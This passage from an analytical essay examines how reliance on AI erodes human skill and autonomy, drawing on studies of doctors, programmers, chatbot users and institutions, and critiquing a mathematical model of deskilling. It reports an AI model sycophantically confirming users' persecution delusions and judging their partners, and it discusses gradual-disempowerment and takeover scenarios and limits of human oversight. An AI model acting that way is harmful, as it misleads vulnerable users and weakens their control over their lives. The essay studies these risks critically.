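A student whose AI tutor withholds answers can ask an ordinary chatbot instead. ChatGPT and Claude, Anthropic's AI model, both offer learning modes, but people have to choose them, and a tired student may not. Russell's machine that refuses to tie its owner's shoelaces would have the same problem if the owner could buy one that didn't refuse. Schools can avoid this for some work by having students do it in the classroom. Employers could presumably do something similar, but they would be paying people to work more slowly.

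Detection fell at the Polish centres even though they already did many examinations without AI, so keeping some examinations free of AI may not be enough to prevent a decline. If the doctors had stopped searching carefully, it might help more to show each of them their unaided detection rate every month, so that they notice a fall while it is still small.

Pedersen and colleagues recommend giving AI mainly to trainees and doctors early in their careers, because they are the ones who find more polyps with it. That makes sense for the patients being examined. But the newer doctors' advantage mostly faded once the AI was removed, so they don't seem to have learned much from it, and trainees have the most to learn. A hospital could follow the recommendation and still have trainees search first without the AI, then turn it on for a second look. This would take longer, and nobody in these studies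 tried it.

### Who will check the code?

In *When AI builds itself* (June 2026), Anthropic reported that Claude had written more than 80 per cent of the code merged into the company's own software in May 2026. The company measured this itself and has an interest in the result. The figure also does not measure Claude's share of the work, because people may still decide what to build and review the code. Even if the true figure is much lower, someone has to be able to tell whether the code is correct.

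The people who review AI-written code today mostly learned to program before AI could do it for them. They are like the former manual operators Bainbridge described, whose skills the automated plants still relied on. Whether their successors will be as good depends on how they learn, and the little evidence there is isn't reassuring. Shen and Tamkin found the biggest gap in the ability to find mistakes, the skill a reviewer needs most. Their study used a chat assistant built on GPT-4o, a 2024 model. Newer coding agents carry out whole tasks with less involvement from the programmer, and Shen and Tamkin expect these to be worse for learning.

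Checking usually takes less skill than doing. A pupil can check a calculator's answer to a multiplication, for example, by making a rough estimate. With code, this is true only up to a point. A reviewer can run a program and see whether it prints the right answer without knowing how to write it. But unless she understands how such programs go wrong, she can't easily see that it will fail when two customers order the last item at the same moment. Other AI systems can look for faults like this, and companies will certainly use them, but someone will then have to judge whether those systems work well, which isn't obviously easier than checking the code.

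AI can leave experienced people better at their work. Contractor and Reyes cite a 2026 experiment by Autor and colleagues in which senior patent lawyers, but not junior ones, did better unaided work after using an AI drafting assistant. Perhaps the senior lawyers knew enough to recognize what was good in the drafts and learn from it. A firm that noticed this might hire experienced people and give beginners' work to AI. This would work well until the experienced people retired and the firm had not trained anyone to replace them.

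## Leaving decisions to AI, in private life and in institutions

A woman who asks a chatbot whether to leave her husband loses no skill by asking, at least the first time, unlike a firm that has stopped training beginners. But if she does whatever it recommends, she has handed over a decision that most people would want to make for themselves. Companies and governments also hand over decisions to AI, and the people affected may never know.

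### What people let an assistant decide

Sharma, McCain and colleagues (2026), in *Who's in Charge?*, analysed 1.5 million conversations that people had with Claude between 12 and 19 December 2025. Sharma and McCain worked at Anthropic, which makes Claude. They wanted to know how often an assistant might leave people less in charge of their own lives. On their definition, a person is "situationally disempowered" to the extent that

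1. her beliefs about reality are inaccurate,
2. her value judgments aren't authentically her own, or
3. her actions don't fit her values.

Suppose a woman is deciding whether to support a development that would clear a forest. An AI assistant might convince her that the forest is only scrubland. It might press her into putting the economy first when she cares more about wildlife. Or she might be short of time, ask it to write her comment to the planners, and send something that doesn't express her view. In the last case she could have written the comment herself, so she is disempowered without having lost any ability.

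People can also lose a skill without being disempowered in this sense. Sharma and colleagues give the example of someone who forgets how to navigate by the stars but has GPS. Dependence differs from both, since a person might depend heavily on an assistant that always told her the truth. The definition is rather broad, because it counts anyone with a false belief as slightly disempowered, even if the belief came from a newspaper.

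Conversations seldom reveal a person's values, so the researchers mostly measured the potential for disempowerment. They compare this to the position of a doctor, who has power over a patient because she controls his prescriptions and explains his illness to him, whether or not she misuses that power. One AI model filtered out irrelevant conversations, such as purely technical ones, and a stronger model rated the potential in the rest as none, mild, moderate or severe. On a test set, more than 95 per cent of the ratings fell within one level of a human's rating. That is a loose standard, because a rater who always answered "mild" would meet it in every case except those a human rated severe.

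The stronger model also checked for signs that the harm had happened, such as a user acting on a false belief or regretting a message they had sent.

| What the AI could distort | What a severe case looks like | Conversations with signs of actual harm |
|---|---|---|
| Beliefs | The AI confirms a user's delusion about a government plot | 0.048% |
| Value judgments | The user trusts only the AI to say what is right | None found |
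| Actions | The user leaves many decisions, in many areas of life, to the AI | 0.018% |

Among the severe risks, the risk of distorted beliefs was the most common, appearing in 0.076 per cent of conversations, or about one in 1,300. At that rate, a chatbot with 100 million conversations a day would have about 76,000 such conversations daily. The figures for actual harm are probably too low, since someone who regrets following an assistant's advice may never go back and tell it.

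The risk was greatest in personal matters. Including moderate cases, the rate was about 8 per cent in conversations about relationships and lifestyle, about 5 per cent in those about health or about society and culture, and below 1 per cent in those about software development, which made up about 40 per cent of all use.

The assistant rarely made things up. More often it agreed too readily. When people believed that spies or relatives were persecuting them, it told them the evidence was "CONFIRMED". It also judged people it had never met, calling users' partners toxic or narcissistic, and some users ended relationships based on these judgments. Others asked it to write every message in a courtship, and it gave them exact wording, emojis and instructions to wait three or four hours before sending. After sending a partner or relative messages the assistant had written, some users wrote that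 "it wasn't me".

Friends also tell people that their partners are narcissists and help them write messages. The study doesn't compare what people did with Claude to what they would have done without an assistant, so it can't show whether Claude gave worse advice than they would have got elsewhere.

### Why people may not object

Sharma and colleagues also examined user ratings in a separate set of more than 500,000 conversations that people had marked with a thumbs-up or thumbs-down. Conversations with moderate or severe potential for disempowerment got a larger share of thumbs-up than average, as did those in which people had apparently come to believe something false. Ratings were well below average only when there were signs that people had acted against their values or made judgments that weren't their own, and many of these users had already expressed regret.

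This is awkward for companies that train assistants on what users like. The researchers tested a preference model, a program that predicts which answers people will prefer and is used to train assistants. They had it choose among answers to 360 prompts, such as requests for a moral verdict, that were designed to invite disempowering answers. Picking the answers it scored highest did not make disempowering answers much more or less common. Ordinary training of this kind may therefore do little to change the problem.

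In the same feedback data, conversations with moderate or severe potential became more common between late 2024 and late 2025, especially from about June 2025. Sharma and colleagues don't claim to know why. New versions of Claude came out at about that time, but users may also have become more willing to confide in it. Or fewer people may have complained about simple mistakes as the models improved, which would have made personal conversations a larger share of the feedback.

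The researchers saw each conversation separately, so they couldn't follow anyone over time. Someone who asks an assistant about one hard decision a year looks the same in these data as someone who asks about a different one every day. The study also covers only one company's assistant, and that company's own model rated the conversations. The model made some odd mistakes, such as flagging some users who had ordered the AI to call them "Master" when the task was to identify users who treated the AI as their master.

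One of its scales comes close to measuring dependence as defined here. People at the severe end say they can't get through the day without the assistant, and some asked whether to shower or eat first. About a quarter of the conversations with moderate or severe reliance came from people who had nobody else to turn to or had rejected the help they were offered. For them, an assistant may be a poor substitute for company but still better than nothing, so it is hard to say what they should do instead.

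### Young adults who feel dependent

In *Always Want to Use it for Everything* (2026), Milton, Ajmani and colleagues surveyed 290 Americans aged 18 to 25 who used chatbots at least once a week. The survey ran from June to August 2025, and 74 respondents agreed that they were dependent on chatbots. The sample came from a survey website and a newsletter for interns, so we can't conclude that a quarter of young Americans feel this way.

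The respondents traced dependence to using a chatbot habitually and for everything, wanting to save time, and delegating thinking itself, including learning, decisions and the handling of emotions. One said they had "completely depended on AI" to pass a maths class. Another needed to talk to a chatbot before making any decision. A third had noticed an acquaintance asking a chatbot to plan their children's daily routine and took this as a sign of struggling, although parents have been getting such routines from books for generations.

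They also described how dependence had affected them. A programmer felt their coding skills fading after months of mostly reviewing code, and others had lost confidence. One felt almost helpless without a chatbot, despite knowing they could learn new things alone. Yet those who felt dependent agreed more strongly than the others that they used AI to improve their abilities. AI could have improved some abilities while others faded, but nobody tested any of them, and the trials of students and programmers suggest that people are unreliable judges of what they have learned.

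Those who felt dependent typically used a chatbot several times a day, while the rest used one several times a week. The length of each session made no clear difference. Some US states require companion chatbots to warn people after three hours of use, but a student who asks forty quick questions a day would never see the warning. Milton and colleagues say their results alone don't justify changing the law.

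The researchers also gave everyone several existing questionnaires on AI dependence, and the people who called themselves dependent mostly disagreed with the statements. When asked whether losing access would be unbearable, they typically chose the strongest level of disagreement. Milton and colleagues conclude that the questionnaires, many of which borrow from research on addiction, miss what dependence on AI is like. But some of these people may just have a habit they dislike and could give up without serious loss. The student who needs AI to pass maths is harder to classify, because someone can feel calm about losing a chatbot and still fail the exam without it.

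### If the machine really does choose better

Krook (2025), in *When Autonomy Breaks*, argues that even excellent advice from AI would be a threat. He imagines an artificial general intelligence (AGI), a machine that can do most of what people can do. His AGI is far cleverer than people and acts in their best interests. People would let it make more and more of their decisions because it decided better than they did. Institutions would then begin to resist human decisions as slow and error-prone. Eventually people would have to choose between running their own lives badly and obeying the machine.

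Krook compares this to a conservatorship, in which a judge gives a guardian control over the affairs of someone who can't manage them. The singer Britney Spears lived under one from 2008 to 2021, with her father in charge, while she kept performing around the world. She told the court in 2021 that she wanted her life back. But she and her fans disputed that the arrangement was good for her, so her case doesn't show whether people would mind a guardian who always chose well. The arrangement also ended because she could ask a court to end it. Krook's AGI would presumably have no court above it, which seems more worrying than its intelligence.

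Krook's best example is the self-driving car. He cites a study of insurance claims that found 92 per cent fewer injury claims for Waymo's driverless cars than for human drivers. If that holds up, it is a good reason to let the machine drive. Krook then imagines a car that won't take its owner to a friend's birthday party because it is raining. This repeats the humanoids' mistake, which doesn't follow from handing over the driving. The owner can let the car drive and still decide where to go and whether the party is worth a small risk, provided the car obeys her.

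Krook thinks it would become illogical to decide for oneself and get worse results than a machine would. That depends on what counts as a result. If someone wants to choose her own career, a machine that picks a better-paid one has not given her what she wanted. People can also take good advice and remain free, as long as they can refuse it without too great a penalty. Insurers might penalize refusal by charging more to anyone who ignored the machine, and employers might do so by promoting those who followed it. Krook is right to look at institutions, because they could penalize a choice so heavily that few people would make it.

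### Why institutions might stop serving people

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) starts with institutions and argues that people could permanently lose control of society without any machine seizing it. Raymond Douglas and David Duvenaud worked on both this paper and the later study of Claude conversations.

1. Economies, governments and cultures serve people tolerably well. This is partly because people vote and choose what to buy, and partly because these systems can't run without human work and thought.
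2. AI that replaces the work and thought weakens people's influence in both ways.
3. The systems may then drift away from what people want.
4. Where they already reward things that are bad for people, AI will pursue those rewards more effectively.
5. Trouble spreads from one system to another, as when rich companies shape the laws that govern them.
6. If they all drift together, people may end up unable to command resources or influence events, and perhaps unable to feed themselves.

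Most of the concern about institutions relying on AI rests on the idea that institutions treat people well partly because they need them. A government needs workers to tax and soldiers who will follow orders, and some governments have fallen because soldiers wouldn't fire on a crowd. If taxes on earnings bring in 80 per cent of a government's revenue and a tenth of the workforce goes on strike, the government loses 8 per cent of its income and has a reason to negotiate. If AI companies later provide most of the revenue and taxes on earnings bring in only 10 per cent, the same strike costs the government 1 per cent. A government with robot soldiers would have even less reason to listen to its people.

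Kulveit and colleagues point to rentier states, which live on income such as oil money and need little from their citizens. Many of these are undemocratic. Norway is an exception, probably because it was a democracy long before it found oil, which suggests that good institutions can outlast the need that helped to create them. Pensioners also complicate the argument. They do little paid work, yet governments in rich countries spend heavily on them, because they vote and because younger people have parents and expect to grow old. But pensioners live among workers who care about them, and we have no example of a country in which hardly anyone's work was needed.

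In this scenario, people lose power through a series of sensible decisions, none of which hands it over alone. A company lets AI set its prices because a rival has done so and is winning customers. A ministry uses AI to draft regulations because the companies it regulates use AI to find loopholes. An official who refused to use AI might do her job worse. 80,000 Hours' *Gradual disempowerment* points out that people could lose power in this way even if AI developers prevented their systems from scheming against anyone.

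Sharma and colleagues suggest how private habits could contribute to this. Before AI works alone, people who use AI will compete with people who don't. If AI users work faster, they may win even if their work expresses their values less faithfully. More of a society's laws, books and products would then come from people who let an assistant decide what they think.

### Would people let it happen?

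Technology has mostly made people richer and freer, but Kulveit and colleagues argue that AI may not. Earlier machines left people essential for some kinds of work, they say, while AI could replace human thinking almost everywhere. How much this matters depends on how complete the replacement is. Even a small group of people who can't be replaced would have a lot of bargaining power, just as a few hundred air traffic controllers can bring a country's airports to a halt. It is less clear that such a group would use that power to help everyone else.

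A second objection is that people would notice what was happening and stop it. Kulveit and colleagues think noticing may not be enough, because the changes would bring real benefits and a country that held back might fall behind one that didn't. They also doubt that checks and balances would help, since a parliament needs power of its own to restrain companies, and the same process would weaken both voters and parliaments.

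In *Why do we need social singularity?* (2026), Petr Jedlička of the Czech Academy of Sciences objects that such scenarios treat technology as the actor and people as passive. In his view, they include the feedback that makes matters worse but leave out the feedback that would slow the process, such as protest, political organising and the stubbornness of people who feel that someone is taking away their freedom. He borrows an image from the historian Alex Roland, in which a new technology opens a door but people decide whether to go through it.

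Jedlička adds that people respond to what they expect as well as to what has happened. A rumour that a bank is failing can make it fail, because customers rush to withdraw their money. Similarly, the belief that AI is about to take over could set off a social upheaval, which he calls a social singularity, before any AI was able to do so. On this view, the future is likely to include sharp turns and reversals, and countries may develop differently.

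Jedlička is right that a smooth slide is unlikely, but he exaggerates when he suggests that the scenario leaves out resistance. Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance and expect it to fail. The two sides disagree about timing. Strikes work while employers need workers, so even by Kulveit and colleagues' account, people who resisted early would have a good chance of succeeding. But early on, the harms are small and hard to prove, while the benefits are obvious. Jedlička gives good reasons to expect a fight, but not to expect that people would win it. Neither side has measurements that could settle the matter.

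### The problem of switching off

A version of this argument appeared in *Wired* in April 2000, in the essay *Why the Future Doesn't Need Us* by Bill Joy, a co-founder of the computer company Sun Microsystems. Joy quoted a passage he had found in a book by the inventor Ray Kurzweil. According to the passage, people would probably never hand power to machines on purpose, but might drift into depending on them. Machines would make better decisions than people, and society would grow so complicated that people could no longer make the necessary decisions intelligently. By then, switching the machines off "would amount to suicide".

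Joy had some sympathy for the argument before he turned the page and learned that it was by Theodore Kaczynski, the Unabomber, whose bombs killed three people and badly injured one of Joy's friends. Joy called him criminally insane but thought that this didn't refute the argument. That seems right, because an argument's merit doesn't depend on who makes it. Butler had made much the same case as a joke in 1863.

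The passage also considers what would happen if people kept control of the machines. A small elite would hold that control and would no longer need anyone else's work. If the elite were kind, they would look after everyone else like domestic animals. This scenario is closer to *Gradual Disempowerment*, because the danger comes from the powerful no longer needing other people, and an off switch would not help those without access to it.

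The claim that shutting down the machines would be suicide is true only of a sudden shutdown. A society that couldn't survive a week without its machines might still replace them safely over several decades. Campbell's Machine never tried such a gradual withdrawal. But somebody would have to start while the machines were still working well, and few voters would welcome it. Joy wanted people to give up research into the most dangerous technologies, and he was more worried about machines and organisms that could copy themselves than about dependence.

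### Can human oversight work?

Governments have begun to treat the loss of autonomy as a risk in its own right. More than a hundred experts, led by the computer scientist Yoshua Bengio, published the second *International AI Safety Report* in February 2026. The report cites early evidence that relying on AI can weaken critical thinking, and it warns of automation bias, the tendency to accept a machine's output without enough scrutiny. It reviews evidence and leaves the choice of policy to governments.

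The European Union's AI Act of 2024 requires human oversight of "high-risk" systems, including many that affect people's jobs, schooling, credit or welfare benefits. Under Article 14, overseers must be able to understand what the system can and can't do, stay alert to automation bias, interpret the system's output correctly, overrule it and stop the system. The organisation that uses the system must choose overseers with the necessary competence, training and authority.

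These duties were due to begin in August 2026, but an amending law postponed them to 2 December 2027 for uses such as hiring and benefits, and to 2 August 2028 for AI in products that already have their own safety rules, such as medical devices. The National Law Review reported in July 2026 that the amendment had entered into force.

Suppose a benefits office uses AI to recommend which claims to refuse, and a caseworker has to approve each recommendation. If she spent ten years deciding claims herself, she has a fair chance of spotting a bad refusal. Her successor may never have decided one. He can take a course on how the system works and on automation bias, and the office might then meet the letter of the law, but he won't learn from the course that a claimant's odd-looking rent is normal for her street. Training also fades, as the airline pilots in Casner's study found when they had to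 navigate without their usual computer.

The office could have caseworkers decide some claims before they see the AI's recommendation. Suppose a claim takes 30 minutes to decide and 3 minutes to approve. A hundred claims would take 50 hours to decide by hand, or 5 hours if caseworkers only approved the AI's recommendations. If they decided ten unaided and approved the other ninety, the work would take nine and a half hours. That is nearly twice as long as approving everything, but it would still save about four-fifths of the original time. The office would also learn how often its staff and the AI disagree, which it couldn't learn by approving everything. It could also add a few wrong recommendations to see how many the staff catch, as long as someone removed them before they reached a claimant.

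Having a practised person check the AI's decisions works when that person can decide about as well as the AI. If the AI is much better, a caseworker who disagrees with it will usually be wrong, and overruling it will do more harm than good. Bainbridge made this point about control rooms in 1983. People could judge such a system only by its results, for example by following up refused claimants to see whether they were entitled to help.

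Even a skilled overseer checks only whether the system does what the office wants. If the office has stopped caring about claimants, as Kulveit and colleagues fear, she may approve many harsh refusals that are correct under the rules. Claimants would need someone outside the office to appeal to.

The power to stop the system is also less useful when an office can't do the work without it. An office that has kept its caseworkers can switch off a faulty AI and fall behind for a few weeks. If it has let most of them go, switching off the AI means that nobody gets paid, and a manager who knows this will probably leave a bad system running. Article 14 requires a way to stop the system but doesn't specify who should do the work afterwards.

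## A mathematical model of skill loss, and how far to trust it

The manager of an office that leaves its decisions to AI might want to know how much practice would keep the staff competent, and how long they would take to regain lost skills. Most studies of doctors, pilots and students tested people only once or twice, so they can't answer either question. Park and colleagues, electrical engineers at Kyungpook National University in South Korea, tried to answer both with two equations in a March 2026 preprint. They conclude that human skill collapses once AI becomes good enough and that people can't regain it in any reasonable time, but their equations don't support the second conclusion.

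### Two equations

The model rests on three assumptions. People need some skill in order to gain more, they learn only by practising, and they forget what they don't use. H stands for their skill, from 0 (none) to 1 (full competence), and D for the share of the work they delegate to the machine. Skill then changes at the rate

dH/dt = α(H + ε)(1 − H)(1 − D) − βHD

The first part is learning and the second is forgetting.

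| Symbol | Meaning |
|---|---|
| dH/dt | How fast skill is changing |
| α | How fast people learn from practice |
| β | How fast they forget |
| ε | A small allowance, set at 0.01, for learning from scratch through schools or training |
| 1 − H | How much they still have to learn |
| 1 − D | The share of the work they still do themselves |

Learning is fastest at middling levels of skill, because a beginner has little to build on and an expert has little left to learn.

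The second equation describes how much people delegate:

dD/dt = γ(K − H)D(1 − D) + δD²(1 − D)

K is the machine's ability, on the same scale as H. People delegate more when the machine is better than they are, and γ sets how strongly they respond to the gap. They also delegate more when others do, and δ is the strength of this peer pressure. They delegate less only if they are better than the machine by enough to outweigh that pressure.

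People who delegate more practise less, so their skill falls, the machine's lead grows and they delegate still more. For any K below 1, the equations therefore have two stable outcomes. Depending on where they start, people either keep full skill and delegate nothing or lose all their skill and delegate everything.

### A worked example

The first equation is easier to follow if D stays fixed and we ignore ε. Skill stops changing when learning equals forgetting:

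αH(1 − H)(1 − D) = βHD

Dividing both sides by H and rearranging gives

H = 1 − (β/α) × D/(1 − D)

Suppose that β is half of α. The figures below are our own calculation.

| Share of work delegated | Skill that remains |
|---|---|
| One fifth | 0.875 |
| One half | 0.5 |
| Three fifths | 0.25 |
| Two thirds or more | 0 |

People who delegate half of their work lose half their skill, and those who delegate two thirds lose all of it. Putting ε back into the model leaves them a little skill, about 0.1 when they delegate two thirds of the work and 0.02 when they delegate three quarters.

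In general, skill survives only if people do more than β/(α + β) of the work themselves, which is one third in this example. How much they need to practise therefore depends on how fast they forget compared with how fast they learn.

### What the simulation predicts

Park and colleagues take their main predictions from a simulation of 100 imaginary people over 200 steps. At each step, every person randomly either delegates or practises, with odds set by D. Delegating lowers their skill and practising raises it, with some noise, and they then adjust how much they delegate. They start with an average skill of 0.8 and start by delegating a tenth of their work. The learning rate α is 0.05 and the forgetting rate β is 0.03.

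| Machine's ability (K) | Skill at the end |
|---|---|
| Below 0.80 | Above 0.80 |
| 0.85 | 0.594 |
| 0.90 | 0.162 |
| 0.95 | 0.045 |

The fall is steepest near K = 0.85, where a 0.01 improvement in the machine lowers people's skill by about 0.12. The researchers call this the enrichment paradox, after a 1971 result in ecology that a richer food supply for prey can destabilise the populations of both predators and prey.

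Occasional breakdowns help, because they force people to practise. With K at 0.9, people end with a skill of 0.127 if the machine never fails and 0.346 if it fails in a quarter of the steps. Compulsory practice works the same way. Making people do 20 per cent of tasks unaided raises their final skill from 0.159 to 0.305.

The paper describes this as preserving 92 per cent more skill, which is easy to misread as preserving 92 per cent of the original skill. People who started at 0.8 still lose about three fifths of their skill and end barely above 0.3, the level the paper treats as collapse. They need 40 per cent compulsory practice to finish above 0.5.

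The model also covers the common reply that people freed from one skill can improve another. If they use all the saved time to practice a second skill, their average skill rises a little. The gain disappears once AI is good at the second skill too.

### Where the threshold comes from

The simulation includes a number called "scope" that appears in neither equation. It is the share of tasks that AI can do, and the researchers set it at 0.7. With their values of α and β, the printed equation requires people to keep 37.5 per cent of the work. If they kept only 20 per cent, their skill would eventually fall below 0.01, far short of 0.305. Scope probably explains most of the difference, because it leaves people with some tasks that AI can't do. If so, the result about compulsory practice depends heavily on a guess about how many tasks AI can do.

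The model also relies on scope to explain why calculators did no great harm. Calculators are better than people at arithmetic, so under the printed equations everyone should have stopped calculating and forgotten how. The paper avoids this result by giving calculators a scope of 0.01, compared with 0.60 for the slave economy of ancient Rome and 0.80 for AI in 2030. It presents these values as rough estimates.

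The threshold of 0.85 also depends on where people start. In the paper's supplement, people who begin with a skill of 0.95 and delegate only 2 per cent of their work keep nearly all their skill for every K below 1. The paper attributes the threshold to random fluctuations that push people from one outcome towards the other. But when K is above 0.8, the machine is also better than the average person from the first step, which gives people a reason to delegate before any fluctuation occurs.

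A rival model, in *Path Dependence under Adaptive AI Delegation* (Huang and Vishnoi, 2026), also has skill grow with practice and fade with delegation, while people delegate more if the machine outperforms them. It too has two stable outcomes, and it makes explicit that the outcome depends on where a person starts. In this model, though, the boundary between the outcomes moves smoothly as AI improves, and each combination of skill and reliance has its own tipping point. Beginners are the most vulnerable, since even modest delegation can lead them toward low skill. People who overestimate the machine are also more likely to end up with low skill.

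The two models disagree about how much skill survives if delegation stays fixed. In Huang and Vishnoi's, it settles at

(1 − D)/(1 − D + ΔD)

where Δ is the strength of forgetting. If Δ is one half, someone who delegates two thirds of the work keeps a skill of 0.5, whereas the worked example above left them with almost nothing. The difference comes from a technical choice. Huang and Vishnoi let forgetting fade faster than learning as skill approaches zero, while in the other model the two shrink together. We have found no data that would show which is right, and Huang and Vishnoi say that they mean their model to show general patterns rather than to give calibrated numbers.

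In all the models, more help from AI can mean less skill, but their agreement is weak evidence because each assumes that help displaces practice. *Human-AI Productivity Paradoxes* (2026) reaches a similar conclusion, but it treats AI and effort as perfect substitutes and says that the loss of skill follows "mechanically".

### Fitting the model to data

Park and colleagues estimated the forgetting rate from the studies of Turkish students, Polish endoscopists, Montreal drivers and American pilots. For each study, they took one percentage decline and one length of time and calculated

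β = −ln(1 − decline)/time

For the endoscopists, a fall of 21 per cent in 12 weeks gives a rate of skill loss of 0.02 per week. But the formula gives a rate for any decline, so the four fits don't test the model, and the researchers concede that they can't test it with a single time point. The formula also omits learning, so it seems ill-suited to students in a mathematics lesson.

Some of the figures treated as declines also don't measure a decline. The drivers' 30 per cent comes from a correlation, the pilots' 38 per cent is an error rate, and the students' 17 per cent is a gap between two groups.

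The learning rate, α, varies even more, because the paper gives it three different values. We can put each pair of values into the rule from the worked example to see how much of the work people would have to keep.

| Where the values come from | α | β | Minimum share of work to keep |
|---|---|---|---|
| Polish endoscopists | 1.0 | 0.02 | 2% |
| School tests in 15 countries | 0.013 | 0.004 | 24% |
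| The simulation | 0.05 | 0.03 | 37.5% |

The first α is a convention, not a measured value. A hospital couldn't tell from the model whether its doctors should work unaided on one patient in fifty or three in eight.

The paper's most serious evidence comes from PISA, an international assessment of 15-year-olds. The researchers fitted their model to 102 mathematics scores from 2003 to 2022, using internet access as a stand-in for delegation. The model has three parameters and accounts for 94.6 per cent of the variation in scores. Two simpler models fit slightly better but use 16 and 30 parameters. On BIC, a standard measure that penalises each extra parameter and for which lower is better, the skill model scores 521, against 547 and 541 for the other two.

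However, three shared parameters can't explain why Finnish students began so far ahead of Indonesian ones. The model presumably takes each country's starting score from the data. Counting those 15 starting scores as parameters raises its BIC to about 590 and puts it last. The decline could also have other causes, since many things besides internet access changed between 2003 and 2022. The researchers acknowledge that these data can't establish a cause.

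### What should have been visible since 2023

The paper measures K by dividing an AI model's scores by those of human experts on four tests, covering general knowledge, programming, medicine and law, and averaging the results. GPT-3.5 scores 0.57 and GPT-4, released in March 2023, scores 0.86. Later models score 0.94 or higher. A lower estimate of GPT-4's performance on the bar exam, the American test for lawyers, would lower its score to 0.83, but with either figure AI passed the threshold by the middle of 2024.

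The simulation's steps have no stated length, so it is hard to say what should have happened by now, and therefore hard to refute the prediction. A collapse that takes 200 steps should be almost complete if a step is a week, but if a step is a month, only about a fifth of the time has passed.

The values fitted to the school tests allow a rough check, if their unit of time is a year. Even if students delegated everything, the average mathematics score could fall by only about 6 points in three years. OECD's *Student performance in PISA 2025* reports that the score fell by 9 points between 2022 and 2025, to 463, which is faster than the fitted model allows. Reading fell by 14 points. Science didn't change, which AI can't easily explain. The sharp drop in mathematics also began after 2018, before students had GPT-4.

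AI may still have contributed. OECD's *PISA 2025 Results* reports that 46 per cent of students in the mostly rich OECD countries use chatbots at least weekly to help them learn. Students who said they didn't use AI to draft written assignments performed better than those who said they did (OECD, 2026), but weaker students may simply be more inclined to use it.

Medicine and law are better fields to check, because the paper uses exams in both to measure K. Future lawyers and doctors still sit these exams without AI. The average July score on the multiple-choice part of the bar exam was 140.3 in 2022, 140.5 in 2023, 141.8 in 2024 and 142.4 in 2025 (The Bar Examiner, 2025). NCBE (2025), which sets the exam, announced that the 2025 average was the highest since 2013, excluding 2020. The national average on a medical licensing exam also rose, from 248 in 2022–23 to 250 in 2024–25, according to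 USMLE's *Step 2 CK Annual School Report*.

More recent scores are lower. NCBE (2026) reports a July average of 140.7, and TaxProf Blog's *July MBE Scores Fall* asks whether AI is to blame, since these candidates had entered law school with better grades and test scores. But ten jurisdictions had just moved to a different exam, so the mix of candidates changed. The medical average was 245 for part of 2025–26, in figures that no longer include Canadian schools. These falls are worth watching, but so far they look nothing like a collapse.

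Exam candidates aren't typical, because they have to work without AI on the day and so have a strong reason to practise. Their scores are weak evidence about lawyers who qualified ten years ago. But an exam, a professional rule or enjoyment can keep people practising even when the machine is better, and the second equation leaves these reasons out. In it, people consider only whether the machine is better than they are and whether others are using it.

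### How long relearning would take

The paper's bleakest claim is that the loss of skill is practically irreversible. If people have no skill (H = 0) and stop using the machine completely (D = 0), skill grows at αε, or 0.0005 per step. Park and colleagues put the recovery time at about 1/(αε), which is 100/α, or 2,000 steps. Elsewhere they say a society that delegated for a decade would need centuries of practice to recover.

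This treats people as if they kept learning at the speed of their first day. (Even at that speed, they would reach a skill of one half in 1,000 steps.) In the equation, learning speeds up as skill grows, because people have more to build on. With D = 0, we can rearrange it as

dH/[(H + ε)(1 − H)] = α dt

To integrate the left side from H = 0 to H = ½, we split the fraction in two:

1/[(H + ε)(1 − H)] = [1/(1 + ε)] × [1/(H + ε) + 1/(1 − H)]

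The first piece gives ln[(½ + ε)/ε] and the second gives ln 2, so

αt = [1/(1 + ε)] × ln[(1 + 2ε)/ε]

With ε at 0.01, the logarithm is ln 102, or about 4.62, and the right side comes to 4.58. People therefore regain half of full skill in about 4.6/α steps, which is 92 rather than 2,000. Elsewhere, the paper gives a recovery time of 77.8 steps, which is almost exactly what our formula gives for people who start with a skill of 0.01 instead of zero.

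With the simulation's values, people relearn faster than they forget. Someone who delegates everything takes about 130 steps to fall from a skill level of 0.5 to 0.01, and would need about 78 steps of full practice to return to 0.5. If the loss took ten years, recovery would take about six.

The result doesn't depend much on ε. If ε were one in a million instead of one in a hundred, recovery from zero would take three times as long, about 276 steps. Recovery is impossible only if H and ε are both exactly zero, meaning that nobody has any of the skill and there is no way to learn it from scratch.

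If a manager switches off a machine with an ability of 0.9 until the staff's skill recovers to 0.5, then switches it on again, the machine will still be better than they are, so they will start delegating and lose the skill again. Under the second equation, with the paper's values, people cut back on delegating only when their skill exceeds K + D, which means it would first have to rise above 0.9. That takes about 135 steps from zero. One long course of retraining would therefore achieve little unless some compulsory practice continued afterwards.

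*AI as Teammate* (2026), on medical training, likewise says that restoring the lost practice is, in principle, a straightforward remedy for deskilling. But somebody has to do the work in the meantime. In the model, people who start from nothing still have a skill below 0.1 after 49 steps, and patients or benefit claimants can't wait that long. An organisation could keep the machine running while staff practise on part of the work, but not if the machine has failed. Park and colleagues sensibly recommend training programmes, written procedures and apprenticeships, which would raise ε. With ε at 0.1, relearning from zero would take about 45 steps.

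All these times come from the equation, and nobody knows whether people relearn in this way. None of the four studies behind the forgetting rates measured recovery. The paper says some of the Turkish students "recovered fully", but those students had never lost the skill. Huang and Vishnoi suggest that researchers record what share of their tasks people delegate and occasionally give them one to do alone. If researchers did this for a few years, including a period after the AI was taken away, they could measure how fast people forget and relearn in the same job.

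## How dependence on a capable machine differs from dependence on a convenient one

People can relearn a skill only if they have time to practise and something to practise on, and few will try unless they suspect that the machine is failing. The five tests below account for these conditions, which a forgetting rate does not measure. They also help with machines that are hard to class as capable or convenient.

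### Five tests

The most obvious test is what happens if the machine stops. A driver in Montreal whose satnav fails loses a few minutes, but a long power cut there in winter could kill people.

It also matters whether people can tell when the machine is wrong. To do so, they need evidence from another source. A pupil can check a calculator with a rough estimate, but the managers in Asimov's "The Evitable Conflict" have nothing to check a Machine's plan against.

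Another test is whether people could relearn the task in time. The congressman in "The Feeling of Power" needed a week to learn to multiply, which was soon enough. The crew of Air France 447 had less than five minutes. An autopilot is a convenience for a pilot with a free month and a simulator, but once it has switched itself off over the Atlantic, he is in much the same position as if he had depended on a capable machine. A convenient machine is defined as one whose users could relearn the task with modest effort, but this definition leaves out the deadline, and many of the hard cases depend on how much time people have.

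People who have the skill still need a real alternative to the machine. Williamson's Underhill can make precision parts, but not without a lathe. An alternative that nobody has tested recently may also fail, as several of Spain's black-start plants did.

The last test is whether the machine, or whoever runs it, can act against its users. The humanoids can, as can a company that alters its chatbot or a committee with the power to put people out on the surface to die, but a calculator can't. In Pettit's terms, this power is domination if nobody can challenge it, even if it is never used.

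The table applies the tests to the main cases. Many entries are judgements, especially those for the stories, which show only one course of events.

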